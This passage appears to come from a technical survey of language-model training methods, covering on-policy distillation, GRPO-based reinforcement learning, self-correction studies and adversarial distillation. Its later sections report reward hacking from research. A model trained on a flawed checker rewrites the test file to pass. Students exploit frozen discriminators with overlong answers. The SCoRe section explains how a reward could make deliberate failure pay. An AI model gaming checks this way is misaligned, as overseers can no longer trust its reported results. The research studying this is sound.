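Stronger evidence comes from *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which tested whether a teacher could still solve a problem after the student had started the solution. When the student had written only a short opening, the teacher's accuracy was well above the student's, but it fell quickly toward the student's level as the opening grew longer. This agrees with Pipis and colleagues' test on a single looping solution.

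The paper then applied distillation to only part of each response, with a teacher of 4 billion parameters and a student of 0.6 billion. Training on the first 30 percent of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them. Training on the last 30 percent taught the student almost nothing.

The benefit may come from preventing the first mistakes, with recovery playing little part. But training on late tokens may help little only because the teacher's feedback is poor there, and a better teacher might make them useful. The student can also make many errors in the first 30 percent of a long solution and learn how the teacher would continue.

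*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* proposes to weight each token by how much the two models have disagreed so far:

$$w_t=1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|},\qquad A_k=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_S(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The weight starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the end, dropping fastest where the student departs from the teacher. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, this weighting raised a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 21.4 to 49.3 percent after ten training steps, compared with 42.4 percent for equal weights. By the end of training, the two scores were 49.7 and 48.0 percent. The teacher scored 62.8 percent.

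Wang and colleagues' method, MOTAB, instead has the teacher take over partway through a student's solution. It compares the probability that the teacher gives to each step with a threshold, which is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several next steps may then be acceptable. When a step falls below the threshold, MOTAB searches the earlier steps for the point where the teacher's probability dropped most sharply, because a false assumption may cause visible trouble only later. The teacher continues from just before that point.

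The training text then contains the student's failed attempt, a phrase that marks the change of course, and the teacher's continuation. This is similar to Ye and colleagues' data, except that the student actually made the mistakes. Training on this text raised performance on reasoning tasks by about 3 percent on average. The method goes back to maximum-likelihood training on texts collected beforehand, so the mistakes come from the student before this training and may become outdated as it improves.

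### Cheaper versions and earlier use

On-policy distillation gives up the parallel speed of teacher forcing. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise that keeps most of that speed, for models that answer questions about images. At every position of a reference answer, the student samples four possible next tokens, and the teacher predicts what should follow each. A mask keeps the four alternatives from affecting one another, so one parallel pass handles the whole answer. This is close to scheduled sampling with correct targets, but the student never gets more than one token away from the reference. The full method, which also changes how the student learns to use the image, improved results by 2.6 percent relative to ordinary distillation.

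By late 2026, Zheng, Liu and colleagues had also applied the method to an earlier stage, mid-training, in which a pretrained model continues training on text from a particular field (*Beyond Passive Imitation*, 2026). They first trained two models with teacher forcing on the same billion tokens of mathematical text. Llama-3.2-3B got better at mathematics problems, but Qwen3-1.7B-Base got substantially worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model already had better reasoning habits, which the new text disrupted.

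Their alternative uses the mathematical text only for openings. A small model finds places where the next token is hard to predict, the student continues from there for up to 512 tokens, and a teacher scores the student's 16 most probable tokens at each step. This training improved the Qwen model's results on both sets of test problems.

The result shows that teacher forcing on good text can damage a capable model and that on-policy distillation can avoid the damage. The student's own prefixes may not explain the difference, because the new method also took its next-token targets from a teacher model instead of the web pages. To isolate the effect of the prefixes, an experiment would need to train the same student on the same teacher's probabilities along the original text.

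All these methods need a teacher that is better than the student in some respect, and most need its token probabilities, which companies often keep private. If only the teacher's text is available, a discriminator can score the student's output instead. The developers of the strongest model in a field have no stronger model to copy, so they need another way to judge their model's output.

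## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, 2024 to 2026

For some tasks, a program can check the model's output, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code on test cases. Researchers call training on the results of these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As in on-policy distillation, the model itself writes everything after the question. However, it gets no guidance on how to continue from any particular prefix, because the reward depends only on whether the whole attempt succeeded.

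A reward based only on the final answer suits training a model to recover from its errors. If the model makes an error, corrects it and reaches the right answer, it gets the same reward as if it had made no error.

### One group of answers

A widely used algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Proximal Policy Optimization usually needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same question and uses their average reward. The advantage of answer i, which weights it in the update, is

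$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

DeepSeek's first rewards came from a learned model. When a checker provides the reward, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Every token in an answer still gets the same weight, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

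Suppose the question is how many legs three spiders have, and the model writes eight answers. Five are correct, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

| The answer begins | and continues | Number of answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A spider has eight legs" | to 24 | 4 | 1 | +0.77 |
| "A spider has six legs" | to 18 | 3 | 0 | −1.29 |
| "A spider has six legs" | with a correction, then to 24 | 1 | 1 | +0.77 |

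After "A spider has", the weights add up to +3.10 for "eight" and −3.10 for "six", so the update makes the mistake rarer. After "A spider has six legs", breaking off to correct the number has a weight of +0.77, and carrying on has a total of −3.87. The same update also teaches the model to recover without a teacher writing the correction, but only because the model wrote one unprompted in its eighth answer. Without that answer, the update would only have discouraged every sampled continuation after the mistake. If all eight answers had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing.

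GRPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the gradient. A KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model.

*DeepSeekMath* compares training a model on solutions sampled from its starting version with training it on solutions sampled from its current version. Both methods train a 1.3-billion-parameter model by maximum likelihood, using only solutions that reached the right answer. They did about equally well early on, when the starting and current models were still nearly identical, but training on current samples did clearly better later. The current model had also improved by then, so its solutions may have been better training text as well as closer to what the model would write.

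### SCoRe

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, directly targeted recovery from errors. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt 500 competition problems. Whether or not its solution was right, they then told it that the solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. The second attempts were much worse than the first.

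They then tried maximum-likelihood training on examples of correction. One method, STaR, samples pairs of attempts from the model and keeps those in which a wrong attempt led to a right one. Another, Pair-SFT, pairs a wrong solution with a separately written right solution to the same problem. They also tried a variant of each method that added pairs in which both attempts were right. The table gives percentages of all problems, with their own method, SCoRe, in the last row.

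| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why the supervised methods gave weak results. The first is distribution shift: during Pair-SFT, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting its own attempts. This is the usual criticism of teacher forcing, except that here the prefix is a whole wrong solution.

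The other reason is what they call behavior collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. Training on self-written attempts doesn't prevent this. When they ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, the model gets the same reward for keeping a correct first answer as for correcting a wrong one.

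SCoRe therefore trains in two stages:

1. Reward only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The model can then earn more only by improving its second attempt.
2. Reward both attempts, and add a bonus to the second for progress over the first.

With r₁ and r₂ as the rewards of the two attempts, each 0 or 1, the second attempt earns

$$r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

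where α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α at 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 3 points, keeping a right answer earns 1, and spoiling a right answer costs 2. For any given first attempt, a right second attempt is thus worth 3 points more than a wrong one, instead of 1 point more without the bonus. If the bonus also counted toward the first attempt, the model could do best by failing on purpose, since a failure followed by a correction would earn 3 points and two right answers only 2. First attempts improved by 7.4 points, so this apparently did not happen.

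SCoRe training moved the change in accuracy between first and second attempts from −11.2 points to +4.4. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from the share of problems changed from right to wrong, which fell by 14.4 points, while the share corrected rose by only 1.2. Corrections contributed more on programming problems, which Kumar and colleagues tested with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Second attempts raised accuracy there from 52.4 to 64.6 percent, and the share of problems corrected rose from 7.9 percent before training to 15.2 percent after.

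Two comparisons help isolate the effect of the prefixes. Pair-SFT was nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs by another model, PaLM 2 (59.8 against 60.6 percent), but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs. When Kumar and colleagues kept SCoRe's rewards but stopped drawing the first attempts from the current model, the gain from a second attempt on the mathematics problems dropped from 4.4 points to 0.2. On 500 problems, 4.4 points is only 22 answers, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, these comparisons are some of the most direct evidence that a model learns to correct itself from its own current mistakes. Removing the bonus reduced the gain to 2.6 points, so the reward mattered too.

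### DeepSeek-R1 and the source of self-correction

SCoRe specified when the model should look for errors, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did not in *DeepSeek-R1*. They applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so the reasoning was otherwise unconstrained. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

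The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one solution it broke off with "Wait, wait" and returned to the original equation. Guo and colleagues report that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at one point in training, and say that such behavior seemed to emerge organically. They suspect that human-written example solutions can hold a model back because they often leave out reflection and checking. Ye and colleagues had made a similar point about writers who delete the errors they notice.

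The same paper contains reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning created the habit. The base model was pretrained on web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had seen a significant amount of written-out reasoning. On their account, it could already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. Silver and colleagues' finding that ordinary models sometimes correct themselves is another reason for doubt.

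A policy gradient can only reinforce what the model writes, so some form of the behavior must have appeared early, though it need not have been common. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training. A behavior present in one answer in a thousand would have appeared about 5,300 times, and one present in one answer in a million about five times. Choshen and colleagues' objection that training rarely samples an improbable token still holds, but training now samples enough to reach much less probable outputs than it did in the translation experiments.

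R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek began instead with maximum-likelihood training on thousands of readable example solutions. After that step, the model scored 59.0 percent on AIME, well below R1-Zero but far above the base model's 15.6, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0. The examples probably showed the model a way of working that it could already carry out, since a few thousand of them could hardly have taught it that much mathematics.

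None of these scores measures how well a model recovers from errors. A higher score may come from making fewer errors, and a model that writes "wait" has not necessarily found one. To test recovery, researchers have to give the models text that contains errors.

### Histories with a known share of errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a task that needs almost no thought. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user names one word, and the model has to add its number to a running total and state the result. A turn is scored as correct if the latest addition was right, even if the earlier total was wrong. This avoids a difficulty in Silver and colleagues' experiment, because inherited errors are not counted as new ones.

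Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but accuracy fell with each turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to complete 15 turns without a mistake. Either the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

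Both causes lowered accuracy. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by length. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too.

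This is error accumulation in the strict sense. The evidence is cleaner than in earlier studies because the history's length stays fixed while its correctness varies, and the right answer is certain. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which would lead a model that sees many wrong sums to predict another.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which they reason at length before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, which was part of the models' training, as one possible explanation. It may shift a model from continuing the text in the most likely way toward getting the task right. The paper also links the effect to exposure bias and to Ranzato and colleagues' original proposal.

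Sinha and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, which is that in thinking mode the program removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. Self-conditioning also decreased when they deleted earlier turns from the history of models without a thinking mode. Asking those models to reason step by step or check their answers was not enough. So the experiment shows that a model that works out each turn afresh is safe from its old errors, but not that reinforcement learning taught it to recover from them.

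Thinking models do rely on their own text within a single long answer. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could make in one turn and still get the total right at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six when it had to answer directly. R1, which starts from the same base model, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

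### Wrong drafts and repeated wrong answers

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that reasoning models are vulnerable to a different kind of error. They put one or two wrong solutions to a problem into the prompt, told the model to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The wrong solutions came from the three open models that did best on each task. The tests used only problems that these three sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the wrong solutions contained mistakes that capable models make.

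Across 11 models and 8 tasks, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. These are the percentages of correct answers on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, with 16 attempts at each:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
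| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost little, and nothing on some of the other mathematics sets. Correct drafts generally helped, so longer prompts do not explain the drops. In a number puzzle where a program can compare the structure of solutions, those written with a wrong draft in the prompt resembled that draft more closely than those written without a draft did.

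Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. When the models concluded this themselves, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. A model like GPT-OSS-20B can notice an error and still be influenced by it, so a "wait" in its text is evidence only that it noticed the error.

The models had not written most of these drafts and received them as finished documents, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model continues its own half-written solution. In a further test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous solution, whether right or wrong, and its accuracy gradually declined, whereas the accuracy of a majority vote among independent attempts improved as the number of attempts grew.

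Without using a reward, Cheng and colleagues partly corrected GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to be misled by wrong drafts. They trained it by maximum likelihood to start again after rejecting a draft and to reuse a draft it had found correct. On the 2024 AIME problems, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 percent, compared with 51.9 percent with no draft. Accuracy rose by between 2 and 7 points on three other sets of contest problems, but the model became worse at using correct drafts.

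In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the model appears to have given the same wrong answer several times and the user repeats the question. With wrong answers in the history, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about shapes fell by an average of 37 percent. In seven small open models, most of the wrong choices on a hard science test were copies of the inserted answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the share of copies rose from 70 percent after two wrong turns to 99 percent after ten. The inserted answers were random wrong options, so an answer did not have to be plausible for the model to copy it.

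Nam and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained three small models with the same checkable reward, either on the question alone or on the question plus synthetic wrong answers. Training on the question alone did little for the models' resistance to errors and could weaken it. When a user suggested a wrong answer to school science questions, Qwen2.5-3B was right 72 percent of the time before training, 14 percent after training on the question alone and 92 percent after training with errors. On average, adding errors raised accuracy by 43 percent relative to training on the question alone when the conversation history contained mistakes attributed to the model, and by 60 percent when the user made the mistake.

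Rewarding right answers does not by itself prepare a model for prefixes that training never produces. The added errors also helped DPO, a preference method, so the prefixes mattered under more than one training objective. But the gains varied by task: Qwen3-4B gained about 20 points on tests of social reasoning and nothing on average on tests of logical reasoning. The gains also did not reliably carry over to repeated attempts in which the model faced its own mistakes. Ignoring a planted answer is easier than solving a problem one has just failed to solve. Similarly, synthetic error injection had taught Wu and colleagues' models to spot planted errors better than real ones.

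In the two main studies of reasoning models, errors in the context did not harm Qwen3 models in Sinha and colleagues' tests but badly affected them in Cheng and colleagues'. The tasks explain this difference better than the training does. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, the model can ignore its old answers and work from the list of words. Cheng and colleagues prompt the model to study a flawed solution to the same problem it has to solve, with a flaw that misled a strong model.

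Errors in the middle of a solution are closer to the original worry. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved, altered one step of its solution, cut off the rest and let it continue. Gemma 2 9B gave a wrong final answer in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K's school word problems, 22.3 percent on a test of general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The figures for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were 5.1, 2.7 and 16.8 percent. Human checks suggest that the figures for hard reasoning are too high. Gemma's low rate on word problems is surprising because in Silver and colleagues' experiment, the larger Gemma 2 27B almost never recovered from an error in its opening. Jia and Mu's errors were probably easier to ignore, since they often changed just one number and Gemma mostly continued as if nothing had changed.

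Jia and Mu attribute the resilience of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to reinforcement learning, but that model learned by maximum likelihood from solutions that R1 had written. If this training explains the resilience, then teacher forcing can teach a model to recover from errors, provided that the reference text shows how. Reinforcement learning would still have contributed indirectly, by helping to produce that text.

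### What a single verdict can teach

A verdict of correct or incorrect carries at most one bit of information, even for an R1-Zero answer of the maximum length, 65,536 tokens. The verdicts on all 5.3 million answers therefore total less than 0.7 megabytes. This small total makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning mainly selects among things the base model can already do, although a small amount of information can still change behavior a great deal.

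The verdict also doesn't show which step decided the outcome, so in the spider example even the wrong "six" in the corrected answer received a positive weight. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek tried rewards for each reasoning step, but another learned model produced them, which again risks over-optimization.

Guo and colleagues used fixed rules to reward reasoning because they had found that policies exploit learned reward models in large-scale training. R1 still needed reward models of helpfulness and safety for general requests, and DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training risked exploitation. A rule-based checker is harder to exploit, but it covers only what its rules test. A solution with two errors that cancel out earns full reward, and so does a program that passes every test but fails on other inputs. Guo and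 colleagues consider it an open problem to design reliable rewards for tasks such as writing, so the method has been least useful for the kind of text in which people first noticed drift and repetition.

### Starting from an early checkpoint

Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. If a model solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, 28 percent of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem in 0.1 percent of attempts, only 1.6 percent of groups will, and nearly all the computation is wasted. Developers have usually dealt with this by running reinforcement learning last, after all the maximum-likelihood training.

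Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early in pretraining reinforcement learning can start. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved it at intervals, and applied GRPO directly to the saved versions. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2 percent of GSM8K's problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18 percent. For versions saved from 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the standard sequence of maximum-likelihood training on example solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

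With between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random start, and the reported gains come from the runs that worked. Mathematics made up about a fifth of the pretraining text, an unusually high share. Reinforcement learning helped less on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain substantially, but quadrupling the model's size did not. Saved models that succeeded more often within several attempts did better after reinforcement learning.

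The experiment also bears on the claim that reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model's distribution, making answers it could already give more frequent. Researchers test this by comparing the chance that one answer is right with the chance that at least one of many is. When reinforcement learning followed training on example solutions, the result looked like sharpening, because single answers improved but the chance of a correct answer among 32 fell slightly. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the saved versions raised both chances. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the earlier training on examples, not reinforcement learning, narrows what a model explores. That may be right for small models, but 32 attempts cannot show that an ability is new, because the model might already have produced a correct solution once in a thousand attempts.

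Maximum-likelihood training on example solutions also lowered scores on tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. But with about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, maximum-likelihood training alone gave the best chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct. Averaging the updates from the two methods at every step did best on this measure when there was only one solution per problem, but it made single answers somewhat less accurate.

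## Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained models, 2025 to 2026

Training with a discriminator does not require a checker, but the first text GANs performed worse than an ordinary language model sampled at a lower temperature. In 2025, several groups tried the approach again with much stronger components.

SeqGAN's generator was a small recurrent network trained only on the sentences it was meant to imitate, and its discriminator was also trained from scratch. The new generators are pretrained models with billions of parameters that already write fluent answers, so adversarial training only has to adjust them. The discriminator is often a copy of the generator with an extra output layer, so it starts with the same knowledge of language. GRPO gives a fairly stable policy gradient from one score per answer and needs no rollouts.

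### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, developed Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a form of on-policy distillation that uses only the teacher's written answers. A discriminator replaces the teacher's token probabilities. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

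The discriminator D reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. With y_T as the teacher's answer to prompt x and y_S as the student's, the two models play the game

$$\max_{\text{student}}\;\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\sigma\bigl(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_S)\bigr)\bigr]$$

This is the loss that Ziegler and colleagues used for their reward model, applied to two texts, except that the teacher's answer always counts as the preferred one. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 1, the loss is 0.31. The discriminator lowers the loss by widening the gap, and the student raises it by writing answers that score higher. Training has four steps:

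1. For one pass through about 200,000 prompts, train the student by maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers, and train the discriminator to score those answers above the student's.
2. Let the student write eight answers to each prompt, and use the discriminator's scores as rewards for GRPO.
3. Train the discriminator on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's.
4. Alternate steps 2 and 3 for two more passes through the data.

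Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive what a perfect discriminator would compute. With τ as the teacher's distribution and π as the student's, its score is

$$D^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where c is the same for every answer to a prompt. Apart from c, the average of this score over the student's own answers is the negative of the KL divergence D(π‖τ). Raising the reward would therefore lower the divergence that Huszár recommended in 2015 and that MiniLLM minimizes with the teacher's probabilities. GAD tries to estimate the same quantity from samples of text.

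Chi and colleagues compared GAD with plain imitation, which is maximum-likelihood training on the teacher's answers for the same three passes. GPT-4o rated each student answer and a reference answer it had written itself from 1 to 10. The score is the student's percentage of the combined points, so 50 means the two were rated equally. The first three score columns cover held-out prompts from the training collection, and each of the last three is an average over three other sets of instructions.

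| Student | Before | Imitation | GAD | Before, other sets | Imitation, other sets | GAD, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

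The teacher scored 51.7 on the training collection's prompts. GAD beat imitation everywhere, by 0.5 to 1.9 points in the table. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, a rise from 49.2 to 50.8 equals about half a point on GPT-4o's scale. In almost all comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the other model's less than 30 percent of the time.

The imitating student copied more of the teacher's phrases than the GAD student did but got lower ratings. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that maximum-likelihood training makes a model memorize local wording. Part of the GAD student's gain may instead come from longer answers, if raters liked the extra detail. On the training collection's prompts, the 7-billion-parameter student wrote 414 tokens on average after GAD and 320 after imitation, while the teacher wrote 329. The extra length also means that the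 GAD student did not match its teacher exactly.

The warm-up mattered a great deal. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the same student scored 49.0, slightly below plain imitation. Without its own warm-up, the student scored 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could tell the two sources apart too easily. Using a larger discriminator, with 7 billion parameters, lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

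### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

Chi and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They trained a discriminator for two passes on answers from a warmed-up student, froze it, and then trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. When the discriminator was trained alongside the student, this did not happen for the rest of the training run.

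The difference arises because a frozen discriminator is not trained on the student's new answers. When the discriminator keeps training and the student starts producing long answers because they score well, those answers enter the training data as the losing half of each pair, so length stops raising the score. Researchers collected fresh human comparisons during training for the same reason, but a discriminator needs no human labels because the source of each text is already known.

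A discriminator that keeps training can still be exploited. Because it trains only on the student's latest answers, it can also forget a fault that the student has temporarily stopped making. Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with the student's answers from roughly the last 16 steps, while the student still trained only on fresh answers. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over standard GAD.

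### Later tests of the method

Ma and colleagues' experiments, done mostly at Meta, also serve as a replication. With two student models and three judges, standard GAD beat plain imitation by 0.1 to 2.4 points on average, and all the averages stayed below 50. The students generated the graded answers with greedy decoding, so the gains could not have come from a more peaked distribution with the same top-ranked tokens.

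In the training run examined in detail, the discriminator still picked out the teacher's answer 89 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected if the student had matched the teacher. The derivation assumes a perfect discriminator and describes the method's aim. In practice, the student improved somewhat but remained easy to tell apart from the teacher.

GAD did much worse on competition mathematics. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, applied it to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered without a separate reasoning phase. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 24.2 to 27.5 percent. When the teacher, GPT-5.2, instead graded each of the model's attempts with a single number, accuracy rose to 62.5 percent.

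Both methods trained the student on its own attempts with the same algorithm, so the difference in results came from the judge. Hong and colleagues suggest that the student started so far from the teacher that the discriminator could immediately tell their answers apart, but could hardly distinguish one student attempt from another. When the scores for all eight answers only identify them as the student's work, GRPO has very little to compare. A strong teacher that grades an attempt can check it for mistakes.

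GAD also requires a lot of computation and memory. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors, or about 480 processor-hours, and a discriminator as large as the student has to be kept in memory. *SODA* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs fewer resources, which collects the student's answers once, before training, and contrasts them with the teacher's. The paper also describes GAD's training as severely unstable, contrary to Chi and colleagues' account.

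### A checker and a discriminator together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, gave the discriminator a smaller job. Their method, VARL, is for tasks that have both a checker and human examples. The checker decides whether an answer is right, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote it. The reward is the product:

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y\text{ passes the check}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

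Here φ(y) is the part or summary of the answer that the discriminator reads. A program that passes its tests gets a reward of 0.7 if it looks human with probability 0.7, and 0.1 if that probability is 0.1. A program that fails gets no reward, however natural it looks.

Using D itself as the factor ensures that a correct answer never earns less than a failed one, which earns zero. The logarithm of D/(1 − D) would again lead to the reversed KL divergence, but it is −0.85 at D = 0.3, so the model could gain by failing. Damani and colleagues show that with a perfect discriminator, the average of D is 1/2 when the two distributions match and lower otherwise, but never negative.

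The training setup includes several safeguards against the instability common in adversarial training. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps. It receives only answers that passed the correctness check, so it cannot succeed simply by detecting wrong ones. Half of the model answers it receives are recent, and half come from the whole run. It stops training whenever its accuracy on the latest answers reaches 80 percent.

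The first task was to repair faulty Python programs, with 22,000 human repairs as examples. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50 to 65 percent, and the model's edits were about as small as people's. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the tests alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the program from scratch, despite instructions not to.

GPT-5.5 compared each model's stories with human stories written on the same prompts. During training, another model's preferences served as the checker. VARL raised the share of comparisons the model won from 2 to 22 percent. Training on the checker alone produced a slightly higher share, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human ones. A discriminator can penalize this kind of collapse because a feature that appears too often helps it distinguish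 the model's stories from human ones.

The third task had a deliberately flawed checker. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return its solution with an unchanged test file. The checker ran the returned file, so the model could pass by rewriting the test. When trained on the checker alone, the model cheated in more than 96 percent of its answers, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, it cheated about 1 percent of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent.

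Cheating appeared briefly around step 30 of VARL's training. Damani and colleagues think it then became common enough for the discriminator to recognize it as typical of the model. They suggest that the KL penalty failed because a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. The discriminator's example solutions came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and it worked even though 10 percent of them also contained cheating. If most of them had contained it, the discriminator would presumably have rewarded cheating.

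### What the discriminator cannot teach

Damani and colleagues also trained models on the discriminator's score alone, and these results are the most relevant to the original case. On program repair, the model learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy did not improve. On the number task, it hardly cheated, but it did not get meaningfully better at reaching the target.

This version and VARL both trained the model on text it had written itself. Accuracy rose only when the checker was present, so training on self-written prefixes was not enough. A discriminator trained on human text learns the differences that are easiest to detect, rather than detecting every kind of error, as the early case for adversarial training assumed. A wrong repair can differ from a right one by a single character, and "Spiders have six legs and are insects" reads like a human sentence even though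 it is false.

Story writing is a closer test of the drift and repetition that started the debate. Maximum-likelihood training on 25,000 human stories lowered the model's win rate, and its stories became less coherent and fell into loops. Damani and colleagues link this to compounding errors, citing the work that introduced DAgger. When they trained this model further using only the discriminator's score, its stories stayed close to the human distribution and its win rate rose slightly. The discriminator may therefore help more with fluency over a long text than with truth. However, it was given summaries of each story written by a Gemini model, so its scores depended partly on that model. When it was given whole stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated during training.

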